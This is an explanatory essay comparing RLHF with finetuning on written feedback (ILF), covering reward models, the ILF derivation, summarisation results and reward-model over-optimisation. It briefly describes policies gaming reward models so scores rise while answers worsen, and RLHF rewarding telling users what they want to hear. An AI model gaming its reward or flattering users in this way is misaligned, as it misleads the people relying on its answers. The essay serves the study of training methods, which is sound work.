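# Can feedback-based finetuning replace RLHF? Human effort and model-written critiques

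## The two ways of training on human judgement, and the argument for replacing one with the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of model outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which outputs they would approve of. Developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Feedback-based finetuning is an alternative to RLHF. Someone writes a comment on what is wrong with an output, a model revises the output to address the comment, and developers train the language model on the revision.

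RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is by far the more common of the two methods. Feedback-based finetuning is attractive because a written comment carries more information than a bare preference, but people have to keep writing comments for as long as training goes on. They wouldn't have to if models could write good enough comments themselves, and since 2022 researchers have been trying to find out whether models can.

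### What training does to a language model

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining sets the model's weights, its billions of adjustable numbers, by having it predict the next token over an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009.

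Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. In its simplest form, the model is still trained to predict the next token, but the texts are now questions with good answers, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Tülu 3 405B went through this and several later stages of training. It completes the same prompt with one sentence naming Bush and one giving the dates of the presidency.

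Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model writes a whole response, something outside the model gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Unlike finetuning on good answers, this gives the model evidence about what to avoid as well as what to imitate. A program can compute the reward when the task is a sum, but nobody has a program that checks whether a summary is good, so RLHF bases the reward on human judgement.

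### From comparisons to a reward model

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what became the standard method. They used it at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team finetuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers to get a sensible starting point. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

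The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that people are asked which output is better, rather than for marks out of ten, because their marks are inconsistent with one another and comparisons are easier to make consistently. Even so, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

The reward model is itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. To fit it to the comparisons, developers need a formula that links two scores to one choice. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_A$ and $y_B$ with scores $r$, the probability that a person prefers A is

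$$P(y_A \succ y_B) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B))}}$$

The formula gives a response a 50% chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point and 88% if it leads by two. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the labeller's choice. If the reward model gave response A an 88% chance and the labeller chose A, the penalty is 0.13 and the weights barely change. If the labeller chose B, the penalty is 2.13 and the weights change a good deal. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a score of 4 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

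OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of contractors they had never seen 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other at a similar rate, so there may not have been much more to learn from that kind of data.

### Two uses for the same scores

With a reward model in hand, developers can run reinforcement learning. The model in training, which the field calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, produces responses to prompts, and the algorithm pushes it towards the maximum of

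$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ is a number the developers pick. The second term is a charge for drifting away from the start. If training has made some response ten times more likely than it used to be, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and hence the name "KL penalty".

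*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives one reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable far from that text, and a policy can learn to raise them while its answers get worse, a failure known as over-optimisation. It is less clear how much difference the penalty makes. Anthropic's researchers set it to a tiny value in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) and suspected that they could have left it out.

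For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without human labels, and the reward model supplied every score. Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters, to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without the compute needed to train a policy. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) stresses that the language model's weights don't change. However, Best-of-N takes more compute each time the model is used. At N = 64, each answer requires generating and scoring 64 responses.

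Researchers often use best-of-N as a substitute for RLHF in experiments, which has some theoretical support. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites results that, under some assumptions, best-of-N approaches the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL constraint. But the best reward model for one can differ from the best for the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks every output correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N. In RLHF, such a model can do worse than a less accurate one. Comparing a new method with best-of-N is therefore weaker evidence about how it compares with RLHF than testing it against RLHF directly.

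RLHF has changed since 2022. Lambert now describes it as one part of post-training, the series of steps that follow pretraining, alongside instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They are simpler to run, but they leave the developer without a separately trained scorer to apply to new outputs, and the argument below depends on that scorer.

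### What a written comment adds

Suppose someone posts on Reddit that a flatmate has not paid rent for two months, and asks how to bring it up without losing a friend. A model summarises the post as "My flatmate hasn't paid rent for two months." A reader comments, "This leaves out that the poster wants advice on bringing it up without ending the friendship." A second model can use the post, the summary and the comment to write a better summary, because the reader has pointed out what is missing.

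Now suppose the reader had instead seen two summaries and picked the one that included the request for advice. That summary would also be longer, and perhaps more informal or written in the first person. The choice provides one bit of information, A or B, and any of those differences could explain it. Some developers ask labellers how strongly they prefer a response, for instance on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they then reduce the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model.

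Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected both kinds of judgement. For each of several thousand Reddit posts, the same annotator compared two summaries and wrote a comment on a third, with instructions to name its most important shortcoming. The comments averaged about 20 tokens. In the training data, 77% of them concerned something the summary had failed to cover and 16% concerned its accuracy, a breakdown that choices between two summaries don't provide.

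Each judgement provides at most one bit of information, but reward models learn from thousands of judgements. If summaries that include the request for advice keep winning, whether they are long or short, formal or chatty, the reward model can learn that the request matters. If two features nearly always occur together, more comparisons of the same sort won't separate their effects. Length is the obvious feature to suspect here. When Scheurer and colleagues tested ways of choosing among several revised summaries, their reward model's pick beat a random pick 63% of the time, while the longest summary beat a random pick 65% of the time. The reward model may well have learned something subtler than "longer is better", but that test couldn't show whether it had.

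However, a written comment is harder to reuse than a reward model, which can score any text. The complaint about the flatmate summary is useless for judging a summary of any other post, and it may not even fit a different summary of the same post.

### The argument of 2023

In 2023 the developers of an algorithm called Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF), which finetunes a model on outputs revised in response to written comments, took up this contrast in a post, *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*. Jérémy Scheurer, Angelica Chen, Ethan Perez and their colleagues gave one of its sections the title "Can ILF replace RLHF?" Their answer was that it could not yet do so, though it might later. The reasoning takes up a single paragraph, and it comes apart into four premises:

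1. A reward model stores the human effort that went into the comparisons, and developers can reuse it to train a language model without going back to people.
2. ILF has no such store. It needs new human feedback on each output that it refines.
3. A model (a critic) could write that feedback in place of people.
4. The critic's feedback could be good enough to train on.

If all of these hold, a critic plays the same role in ILF as the reward model does in RLHF, and the objection in premise 2 no longer applies.

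Premise 1 seems accurate as a description of what developers do. The 31,000 unlabelled InstructGPT prompts are an example. A reward model may not stay useful indefinitely, since Ouyang and colleagues also describe collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and fitting a new reward model to them, but each batch of comparisons still supports a lot of training.

Premise 2 follows from the algorithm, which requires a human comment for each training document, so 5,000 refined summaries require 5,000 comments. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* that the finished model needs no feedback at test time. However, developers need more comments whenever they want another round of improvement.

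To support premise 3, the ILF team cited two projects from 2022: OpenAI's work on models that write critiques to assist human evaluators, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The premise is hardly in doubt if read literally, because a chat model will criticise anything on request. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which the team left open. They were optimistic that models would eventually write high-quality feedback but wanted more research before anyone relied on it. They also conceded that comparisons are much easier to collect than good written feedback.

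The team suggested capturing the effort of human commenters in a trained critic. The paragraph doesn't mention that such a critic stores human judgement just as a reward model does, and could go wrong in similar ways, for instance when given outputs unlike any that people commented on. A critic that works from a prompt alone avoids the need to collect comments, but its standards have to come from somewhere else. In either case, premise 4 requires critiques that stay useful as the model in training changes, as well as looking sensible on the outputs available at the start.

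### What "replace" could mean

Whether ILF is good enough to replace RLHF depends on what counts as replacing it, which can be judged by at least three different standards.

On one reading, ILF replaces RLHF if it produces equally good models for the same human effort. To test this, researchers would give both methods the same budget of working hours or money, spend one budget on comparisons and the other on written feedback, and see which model people prefer. Collecting equal numbers of labels would not equalize effort, because Scheurer and colleagues' annotators took about three times as long to write a comment as to make a comparison.

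On a looser reading, ILF could replace RLHF if it produced equally good models, even if that took ten times the human work. The ILF team's results are relevant here because they found that best-of-64 outperformed a single round of ILF, though they hoped further rounds would close the gap.

On the strictest reading, replacing RLHF means using no human comparisons anywhere in the pipeline. A method fails this standard if the critic, or the model that makes the revisions, was itself trained with RLHF, because human comparisons then still shaped the result. ILF is also not the only way to remove human comparisons. In a variant of RLHF called RLAIF, developers keep the rest of the pipeline but have a model supply the comparison labels, so nobody has to compare outputs or write feedback at that stage.

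The wording of the 2023 post points to the equal-effort reading. After discussing the gap in results, the team wrote that ILF could not serve as a "drop-in replacement" for RLHF because it "needs additional human effort to improve". Under the any-cost reading, the additional effort would not be an objection. The team also cannot have had a ban on human comparisons in mind, because in the same paragraph they welcomed approaches that combine written feedback with RLHF.

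Much of the evidence on written feedback doesn't compare it with RLHF. For example, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer et al., 2024) concluded that human-written feedback is more effective and more sample-efficient than training only on demonstrations. That result favours written feedback but doesn't show that it can match RLHF. On the equal-effort reading, premise 4 holds only if an hour of human work on ILF with a critic, including any work spent making the critic, improves the model at least as much as an hour spent comparing outputs.

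## How finetuning on written feedback works

Developers can't train a model directly on a comment such as "this leaves out the request for advice", because the comment is neither a text to imitate nor a numerical reward. ILF therefore has a language model use the comment to rewrite the output, and the model in training imitates the rewritten version.

### From a comment to a training example

For Reddit summaries, one round of the algorithm in Scheurer and colleagues goes like this:

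1. The language model writes an initial summary of a post.
2. A person reads the post and the summary and writes a comment.
3. A refinement model receives the post, the summary and the comment, and writes several new summaries.
4. A judge, which is also a language model, scores each new summary on whether it incorporates the comment. The developers keep the summary with the highest score.
5. Once they have a refinement for every post, the developers finetune the original model to write that refinement when it sees the post alone.

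The next round uses the finetuned model's summaries and new comments on them. For code, Chen and colleagues replaced the judge with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, includes an example in which a poster's boyfriend has invited them to spend Mother's Day with his parents. In the initial summary, the poster felt weird about the invitation and asked whether it was too soon. According to the comment, the summary should also have mentioned that the relationship was new, that the couple hadn't talked about a future, and that the poster couldn't spend the day with their own mother. The chosen refinement included the last two points but dropped the question of whether it was too soon, which the comment hadn't mentioned. When the researchers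 asked the model for a better summary without giving it the comment, it returned the initial summary word for word.

Step 5 leaves out the comment, so the finetuned model learns to write the better summary without learning why it is better. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as typical of early work and points to later methods that keep the comment in the training text. Scheurer and colleagues tried one such method, training a model to write the comment and then the refinement. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones only 26.1% of the time, compared with 36.0% for ordinary ILF. The team suspected that writing both was too hard for the model or that they had too little data.

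Step 3 assumes that the refinement model can do what a comment asks. To check, the team gave GPT-3 models sentences containing up to ten offensive words, with an instruction to remove up to three specific words and change nothing else. The 175-billion-parameter model got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2%, and the two smaller ones less than 2%. The team therefore used only the largest models from then on. Models have improved greatly since, so the quality of the refinements in these studies is a poor guide to what the same algorithm would produce now.

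### Choosing one refinement out of five

The judge's prompt asks whether the new text incorporates the feedback on the initial text, and tells the model to answer Yes or No. Instead of having the model write an answer, the team read off the probability it assigned to each word and computed

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

The division is there because the model gives some probability to other words too.

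In the example of the flatmate who owes two months' rent, the comment is that the summary leaves out the request for advice on how to bring up the debt without ending the friendship. The refinements and probabilities below are invented.

| | Refinement | Yes | No | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | My flatmate owes two months' rent. How do I bring it up without losing a friend? | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
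| B | My flatmate hasn't paid rent for two months and I need advice. | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | My flatmate hasn't paid rent for two months. | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| D | My flatmate is behind on rent and I'm worried about our friendship. | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| E | How do I ask my flatmate for two months' rent and stay friends? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A wins, and the model trains on A. E is about as good, but the developers throw it away along with the rest.

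In the 2023 study, the judge was FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had finetuned to follow instructions. The team worded the question five ways and averaged the scores. On 200 test posts, human raters preferred the judge's pick to a randomly chosen refinement 56.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. A judge no better than chance would score 50%. Picking the longest refinement did 9 points better than the judge and also narrowly beat the reward model.

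A journal reviewer of the later paper by Chen and colleagues objected to this. In their notes for replying, *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses*, the team defended the judge by saying that raters tend to favour longer text whatever it contains, and that they didn't want to train on a spurious shortcut. That seems to me a good reason to avoid choosing the longest refinement, but it also casts some doubt on the ratings. The human-written summaries used for comparison averaged 41 tokens and FeedME's initial summaries 29, so part of the raters' preference for human summaries may have been due to length.

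The 2022 version instead chose refinements by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It kept the refinement whose embedding was closest to the comment's. This worked when the researchers wrote the comments themselves, because those comments often described what the ideal summary would contain. With comments from 31 hired annotators, the method did no better than chance (48.3%).

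### The derivation

Scheurer and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for the algorithm. Suppose that $R(x_1 \mid c)$ measures how good a summary $x_1$ of post $c$ really is. They define an ideal distribution over summaries, in which better ones are more probable:

$$p^*_c(x_1) \propto e^{\beta R(x_1 \mid c)}$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favors summaries with higher scores. If one summary scores 0.1 higher than another, it is 2.7 times as probable when $\beta$ is 10 and about 22,000 times as probable when $\beta$ is 100.

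The aim is to bring the language model $\pi_\theta$ as close as possible to this ideal, in the sense of minimising the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^*_c, \pi_\theta)$. That is the same as minimising

$$-\sum_{x_1} p^*_c(x_1) \log \pi_\theta(x_1 \mid c)$$

which is the usual finetuning loss, except that it covers every possible summary and weights each by its ideal probability. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible summary, and nobody can draw samples from $p^*_c$ either.

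Importance sampling is the standard solution. It draws samples from another distribution, $q$, and weights each one by $p^*/q$ to correct for the difference. Similarly, a pollster who has interviewed twice as many pensioners as there should be can count each pensioner's answer as half. The closer $q$ is to $p^*$, the fewer samples the method needs.

ILF's $q$ is the refinement process itself:

$$q_c(x_1) = \sum_{x_0,\, f} \pi_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\; p(f \mid c, x_0)\; \pi_\psi(x_1 \mid c, x_0, f)$$

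Here $x_0$ is the initial summary, $f$ is the comment and $\pi_\psi$ is the refinement model. The formula gives the probability of getting $x_1$ after one initial summary, one comment and one rewrite. Human effort affects this probability through the comments, because good comments make good summaries more common among the samples.

To get the weights, the team would have had to calculate $q$ for each refinement, which means adding up over every initial summary the model could have written and every comment a person could have made. They assumed instead that $q$ is the same for all the refinements of a post, so that it cancels out. They also replaced the true quality $R(x_1 \mid c)$ with the judge's score. After rescaling so that the weights sum to one, refinement $i$ gets

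$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

With the invented scores above and $\beta$ at 1, refinement A gets 25% of the weight and even C, which ignores the comment, gets 12%. At $\beta = 10$, A gets 56%, E gets 34% and C almost nothing. At $\beta = 100$, A gets over 99%. The last step is to let $\beta$ go to infinity, which the paper calls an extremely low temperature. All the weight then falls on the top-scoring refinement $x_1^*$, and the loss becomes

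$$-\log \pi_\theta(x_1^* \mid c)$$

This is plain supervised finetuning on the best refinement.

The weakest assumption is that $q$ is constant. Scheurer and colleagues justified it by saying that the refinements are all equally good because the human feedback is of high quality. But $q$ measures how likely the process is to produce a text, and two equally good summaries can have very different probabilities. If two 40-token summaries differ by an average of 0.5 in log-probability per token, one is nearly 500 million times more probable than the other. If the refinements were all equally good, the judge would also be unnecessary.

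Leaving out the division by $q$ could change the result. If the process were ten times more likely to produce A than E, the correct weights at $\beta = 10$ would favour E by about 6 to 1, whereas the shortcut favours A by 1.6 to 1. One of the journal's reviewers made the more basic complaint that the mathematics had little to do with the method, because nobody could divide by $q$. In response, the team restored a passage, lost in revision, that stated the assumption.

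The assumption stops mattering as $\beta$ goes to infinity, because any difference in the judge's scores eventually outweighs any fixed ratio between the values of $q$, so A wins either way. But in that limit the ideal distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring possible summary, which five samples are unlikely to include. In practice, the model learns to imitate the best of five refinements according to the judge. This is a sensible training target, but the case for it depends on the judge and the comments being good, which the derivation doesn't establish.

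Some later evidence also suggests that leaving out the weights works better in practice. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own revised answers and tried several forms of importance weighting. Their weights correct for a slightly different mismatch, between how likely the model is to write the revised answer with the feedback and without it. Each weight multiplies the ratios of these probabilities across tokens, so a few answers can end up with enormous weights. Dropping the weights introduced a bias but made training more stable and produced better models.

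Song and colleagues treat ILF as a special case of their framework, and they identify another weakness. ILF doesn't train on the refinements it rejects, so the model gets no evidence about what to avoid. Their better-performing methods compare each refinement's reward with the average reward of the first attempts, and train the model against refinements that score below that average.

### The link with Bayesian inference

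Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution and updates it on evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that RLHF fits this description. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The starting model is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. In this formula, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger value makes the reward count for less, the opposite of its effect in the ILF derivation.

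In an appendix, Scheurer and colleagues interpret ILF as Bayesian inference. They treat "this summary is high quality" as an observation and ask which summaries are probable given that observation. The algorithm alternates between collecting comments and selecting refinements, which produces a better distribution of summaries, and finetuning the model towards that distribution. The argument that the distribution improves is informal. They reason that the initial summary is already reasonable and the comment is informative, so a summary that uses the comment should be better, but this has to be tested by experiment.

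RLHF and ILF both train a model towards a target distribution that favours good outputs, but they measure the distance to it in opposite directions. RLHF samples from the model during training and penalises outputs that are improbable under the target. ILF uses samples that approximate draws from the target and penalises the model for assigning them low probability. A model can do well on the RLHF measure while producing only a narrow range of good answers, whereas the ILF measure requires it to give some probability to everything in the training data.

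The ILF team counted this as an advantage because it lets users draw a varied set of good outputs. I think their derivation weakens this argument. Korbak and colleagues object to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty because its ideal policy puts all probability on the single highest-reward text, and ILF's target does the same when $\beta$ goes to infinity. Any variety in the finetuned model comes from the sampling, since the best of five samples is rarely the best possible text.

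*Imitation learning from Language Feedback* suggests that the difference between ILF and RLHF might matter for safety. RLHF rewards whatever raises the score, which can include telling users what they want to hear, whereas ILF gives the model a specific text to imitate. The post notes that researchers disagree about whether supervised finetuning is safer than reinforcement learning. It also warns that a model trained to imitate AI-written refinements might learn to predict what an AI would write, including a malicious one.

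The Bayesian framework makes it plausible that ILF could achieve the same result as RLHF. But the framework has no term for human hours, so it can't show whether ILF would do so with the same human effort.

### The 2023 summarisation study

The main test of ILF used 5,000 Reddit posts for training and 698 for testing. Annotators compared summaries, commented on them, and wrote an ideal summary of up to 48 tokens for each post. FeedME wrote the initial summaries and five refinements of each. OpenAI didn't let customers finetune FeedME, so the team finetuned GPT-3 175B on the chosen refinements instead. This departs from the ILF algorithm, which finetunes the same model whose outputs people commented on.

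For each post, human raters ranked each method's summary alongside the human-written one. A method's win rate is how often its summary ranked above the human one, with a tie counting as half a win. The team later ran a separate evaluation to include ILF combined with a reward model.

| Method, trained on 5,000 examples where it involves training | Win rate, main evaluation | Win rate, separate evaluation |
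|---|---|---|
| FeedME, no further training | 22.5% | |
| GPT-3 finetuned on FeedME's initial summaries | 27.3% | |
| GPT-3 finetuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| GPT-3 finetuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| FeedME, best-of-64 with a reward model | highest of the five | 45.1% |
| ILF, best-of-64 with a reward model | | 50.8% |

The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points, so ILF's lead of 2.4 points over finetuning on human summaries is about one standard error of the difference, if we treat the two figures as independent. In the separate evaluation, the lead shrank to 0.6 points even though raters judged the same summaries. I'd call that a tie, which is still a good result for ILF because the human summaries were much better than the refinements and a comment takes less effort than a full rewrite.

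A likely reason for the tie is that the refinements were easier to learn. Before any finetuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the human summaries, so the refinements were closer to what it would already have written. The team had also chosen the training settings using the human summaries, so ILF didn't benefit from better tuning.

The row for initial summaries is the most useful control. GPT-3 improved somewhat from imitating FeedME without any comments, and finetuning on refinements added another 4 points. With 100 training examples, ILF did no better than finetuning on initial summaries. Both scored 19.6%, below FeedME itself.

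The combination's 50.8% win rate should be compared with the 36.0% for ILF alone and 45.1% for best-of-64 alone from the same evaluation. Comparing it with ILF's 31.3% from the earlier evaluation would exaggerate the difference, because win rates rose by about 5 or 6 points between the two. The team attributed this rise to noise and to the different set of summaries being ranked.

Best-of-64 beat ILF by 9 points in that evaluation. The reward model had learned from 5,000 comparisons, so the two methods had the same number of labels, but best-of-64 had 64 attempts at every test post and ILF had one. Some of the 9 points came from the extra attempts. The study doesn't directly compare ILF with RLHF, because the team didn't train a policy against the reward model. Doing so would have moved the extra computation into training and let both methods answer with a single attempt.

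The combination matched the human summaries, and the team concluded that a model learns different things from comments and comparisons. That may be true, but the combination also had twice as many labels, and it started from finetuned GPT-3, while best-of-64 alone started from FeedME. The team didn't report running best-of-64 on the model finetuned on initial summaries, a test that would have shown how much of the 5.7-point gain came from the comments.

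### How much did the comments add?

The team also tested the refinements themselves, before any finetuning, on 500 other posts. Raters compared them with FeedME's initial summaries, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. A second set of ratings measured how often a summary addressed the most important point in the comment.

| Type of summary | Preferred to the initial summary | Deals with the comment's main point |
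|---|---|---|
| Refinement without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with the comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

Asking the model to improve the summary gained 9.4 points over leaving it unchanged. Including the human comment added 4.5 points, and selection added another 5.2. Nearly half of the total improvement came without human feedback. The comment's 4.5-point gain is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

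This probably understates the effect of the comments somewhat, because the judge also used them to select a refinement. The comments account for at most the 9.7 points between the top and bottom rows. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed to generate five refinements without the comment and pick the best by some other standard.

The right-hand column is better evidence that the comments had an effect. Supplying the comment raised the share of summaries that addressed its main point by 19 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. But raters didn't like the resulting summaries much better, which suggests that fixing the flaw the comment identified often didn't improve the summary much, or that the model introduced another flaw while fixing it, as in the Mother's Day example. Even after selection, about 43% of refinements didn't address the comment's main point.

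Comments appeared to matter more in the 2022 study than in the 2023 one. Asking for an improvement without a comment gave a win rate of 50.3%, which was effectively no gain. Adding the comment raised the win rate to 60.5%, and selecting among 20 refinements raised it to 67.0%. Two of the researchers wrote the comments, which often listed several changes and explained how to make them, whereas the 2023 annotators had to name one shortcoming as briefly as possible. More detailed comments may well help more, though the 2022 study used only 100 posts and members of the team did the rating.

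That study also found that comments helped most when the initial summary was bad. When raters ranked the initial summary fourth out of five, refinements made with the comment beat the initial summary 83% of the time, compared with 49% for refinements made without the comment. These win rates partly follow from the ranking, since a summary in fourth place has by definition lost to most of the others. Still, the gap makes sense, because a bad summary has more for a comment to fix.

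No experiment has compared a model finetuned on refinements made with comments to one finetuned on refinements made without them, so we don't know how much of ILF's 4-point gain over finetuning on initial summaries came from the human comments. It is also unclear how newer models would change the answer. They would follow comments more reliably, which should make each comment more valuable, but they would also find more of the flaws on their own.

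The main 2022 result is consistent with this. A model trained on 100 comments matched human summaries, with a win rate of 51.0%, but those were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Raters preferred the 2023 annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time, so the later study used a much higher standard.

### More than one round

All the main results come from a single round. The team also tried further rounds on a small scale, with 100 new comments in each.

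Two rounds beat one round plus finetuning on 100 more first-round refinements, but only by 53.2% to 46.8%. In a stricter test, repeated rounds did about as well as training GPT-3 from scratch on the same total number of first-round refinements, winning 49.4% of comparisons after two rounds and 50.9% after three.

The team suspected that the model was forgetting what it had learned in earlier rounds as it trained on new data, so they pooled the refinements from all rounds and trained GPT-3 on them from scratch. The resulting models won 48.9% of the time with two rounds of data and 55.6% with three. The second figure is encouraging because it suggests that comments on an improved model's outputs can be worth more than additional comments on the old outputs, but it comes from only 300 comments.

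## How far a reward model can be reused, and what written feedback costs

Each further round of ILF in those trials required people to write another 100 comments. RLHF also needs new human comparisons eventually, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The difference in human effort therefore depends on how many new outputs a reward model can score before it needs more comparisons, and on how much longer it takes to write a comment than to make a comparison.

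### Defining reuse

Reuse is $n^*/M$, where $M$ is the number of human labels and $n^*$ is the number of freshly generated outputs those labels can supervise in training, with no further human input, before the model's true quality stops improving. In ILF, each comment supervises only the output it is about, so reuse is 1. If 5,000 comparisons produce a reward model that can score 50,000 outputs before true quality stops improving, reuse is 10.

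The definition refers to true quality, rather than the reward model's scores, because of over-optimisation. Scoring more answers doesn't by itself make a reward model less reliable. Developers who use one for best-of-4 can score answers to a million new prompts just as reliably, since the language model keeps producing the same kind of text. The reward model becomes less reliable when they raise N or run reinforcement learning for longer, because both select for unusual outputs that look less and less like the ones people compared.

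### Where the gains stop

Finding the point where quality peaks takes so many judgements that hiring people to make them would be too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model instead. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised against the smaller models' scores, and tracked how the gold score changed.

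It rose and then fell. With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The team fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gains erode. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it successfully at N = 60,000.

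In the reinforcement learning runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Its square root, $d$, was therefore roughly proportional to the number of outputs scored, so the value of $d$ at which the gold score peaks also gives $n^*$, the number of outputs scored by that point. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and could score more outputs before the gold score peaked. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold score that the policy could reach at a given $d$.

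These results probably make reward models look better than they are. The gold model always labelled the higher-scoring output as better, whereas human labellers often disagree. People can also prefer an answer that only looks good, and this setup can't detect that error because it defines the gold score as the truth.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a neat formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the gain over the starting policy is at most

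$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training is allowed and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The reasoning is fairly simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels provide no information about any others. The best anyone can do is to pick the top response among the roughly $2pM$ that are relevant, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows very slowly. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, extra optimisation can't raise the bound.

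Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain at any N closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where M is the number of comparisons, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Buying many more labels at the start is therefore a poor way to make a reward model usable for longer.

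### Fresh labels

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that when a reward model can't represent human judgement perfectly, the weights that best approximate that judgement on the starting policy's outputs differ from the best weights for what the policy writes later. Even unlimited comparisons of early outputs may therefore lead to the wrong final policy.

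The usual remedy is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs, fit a new reward model and train again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for this. If each of $k$ rounds covers a distance of $d/k$, adding up the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

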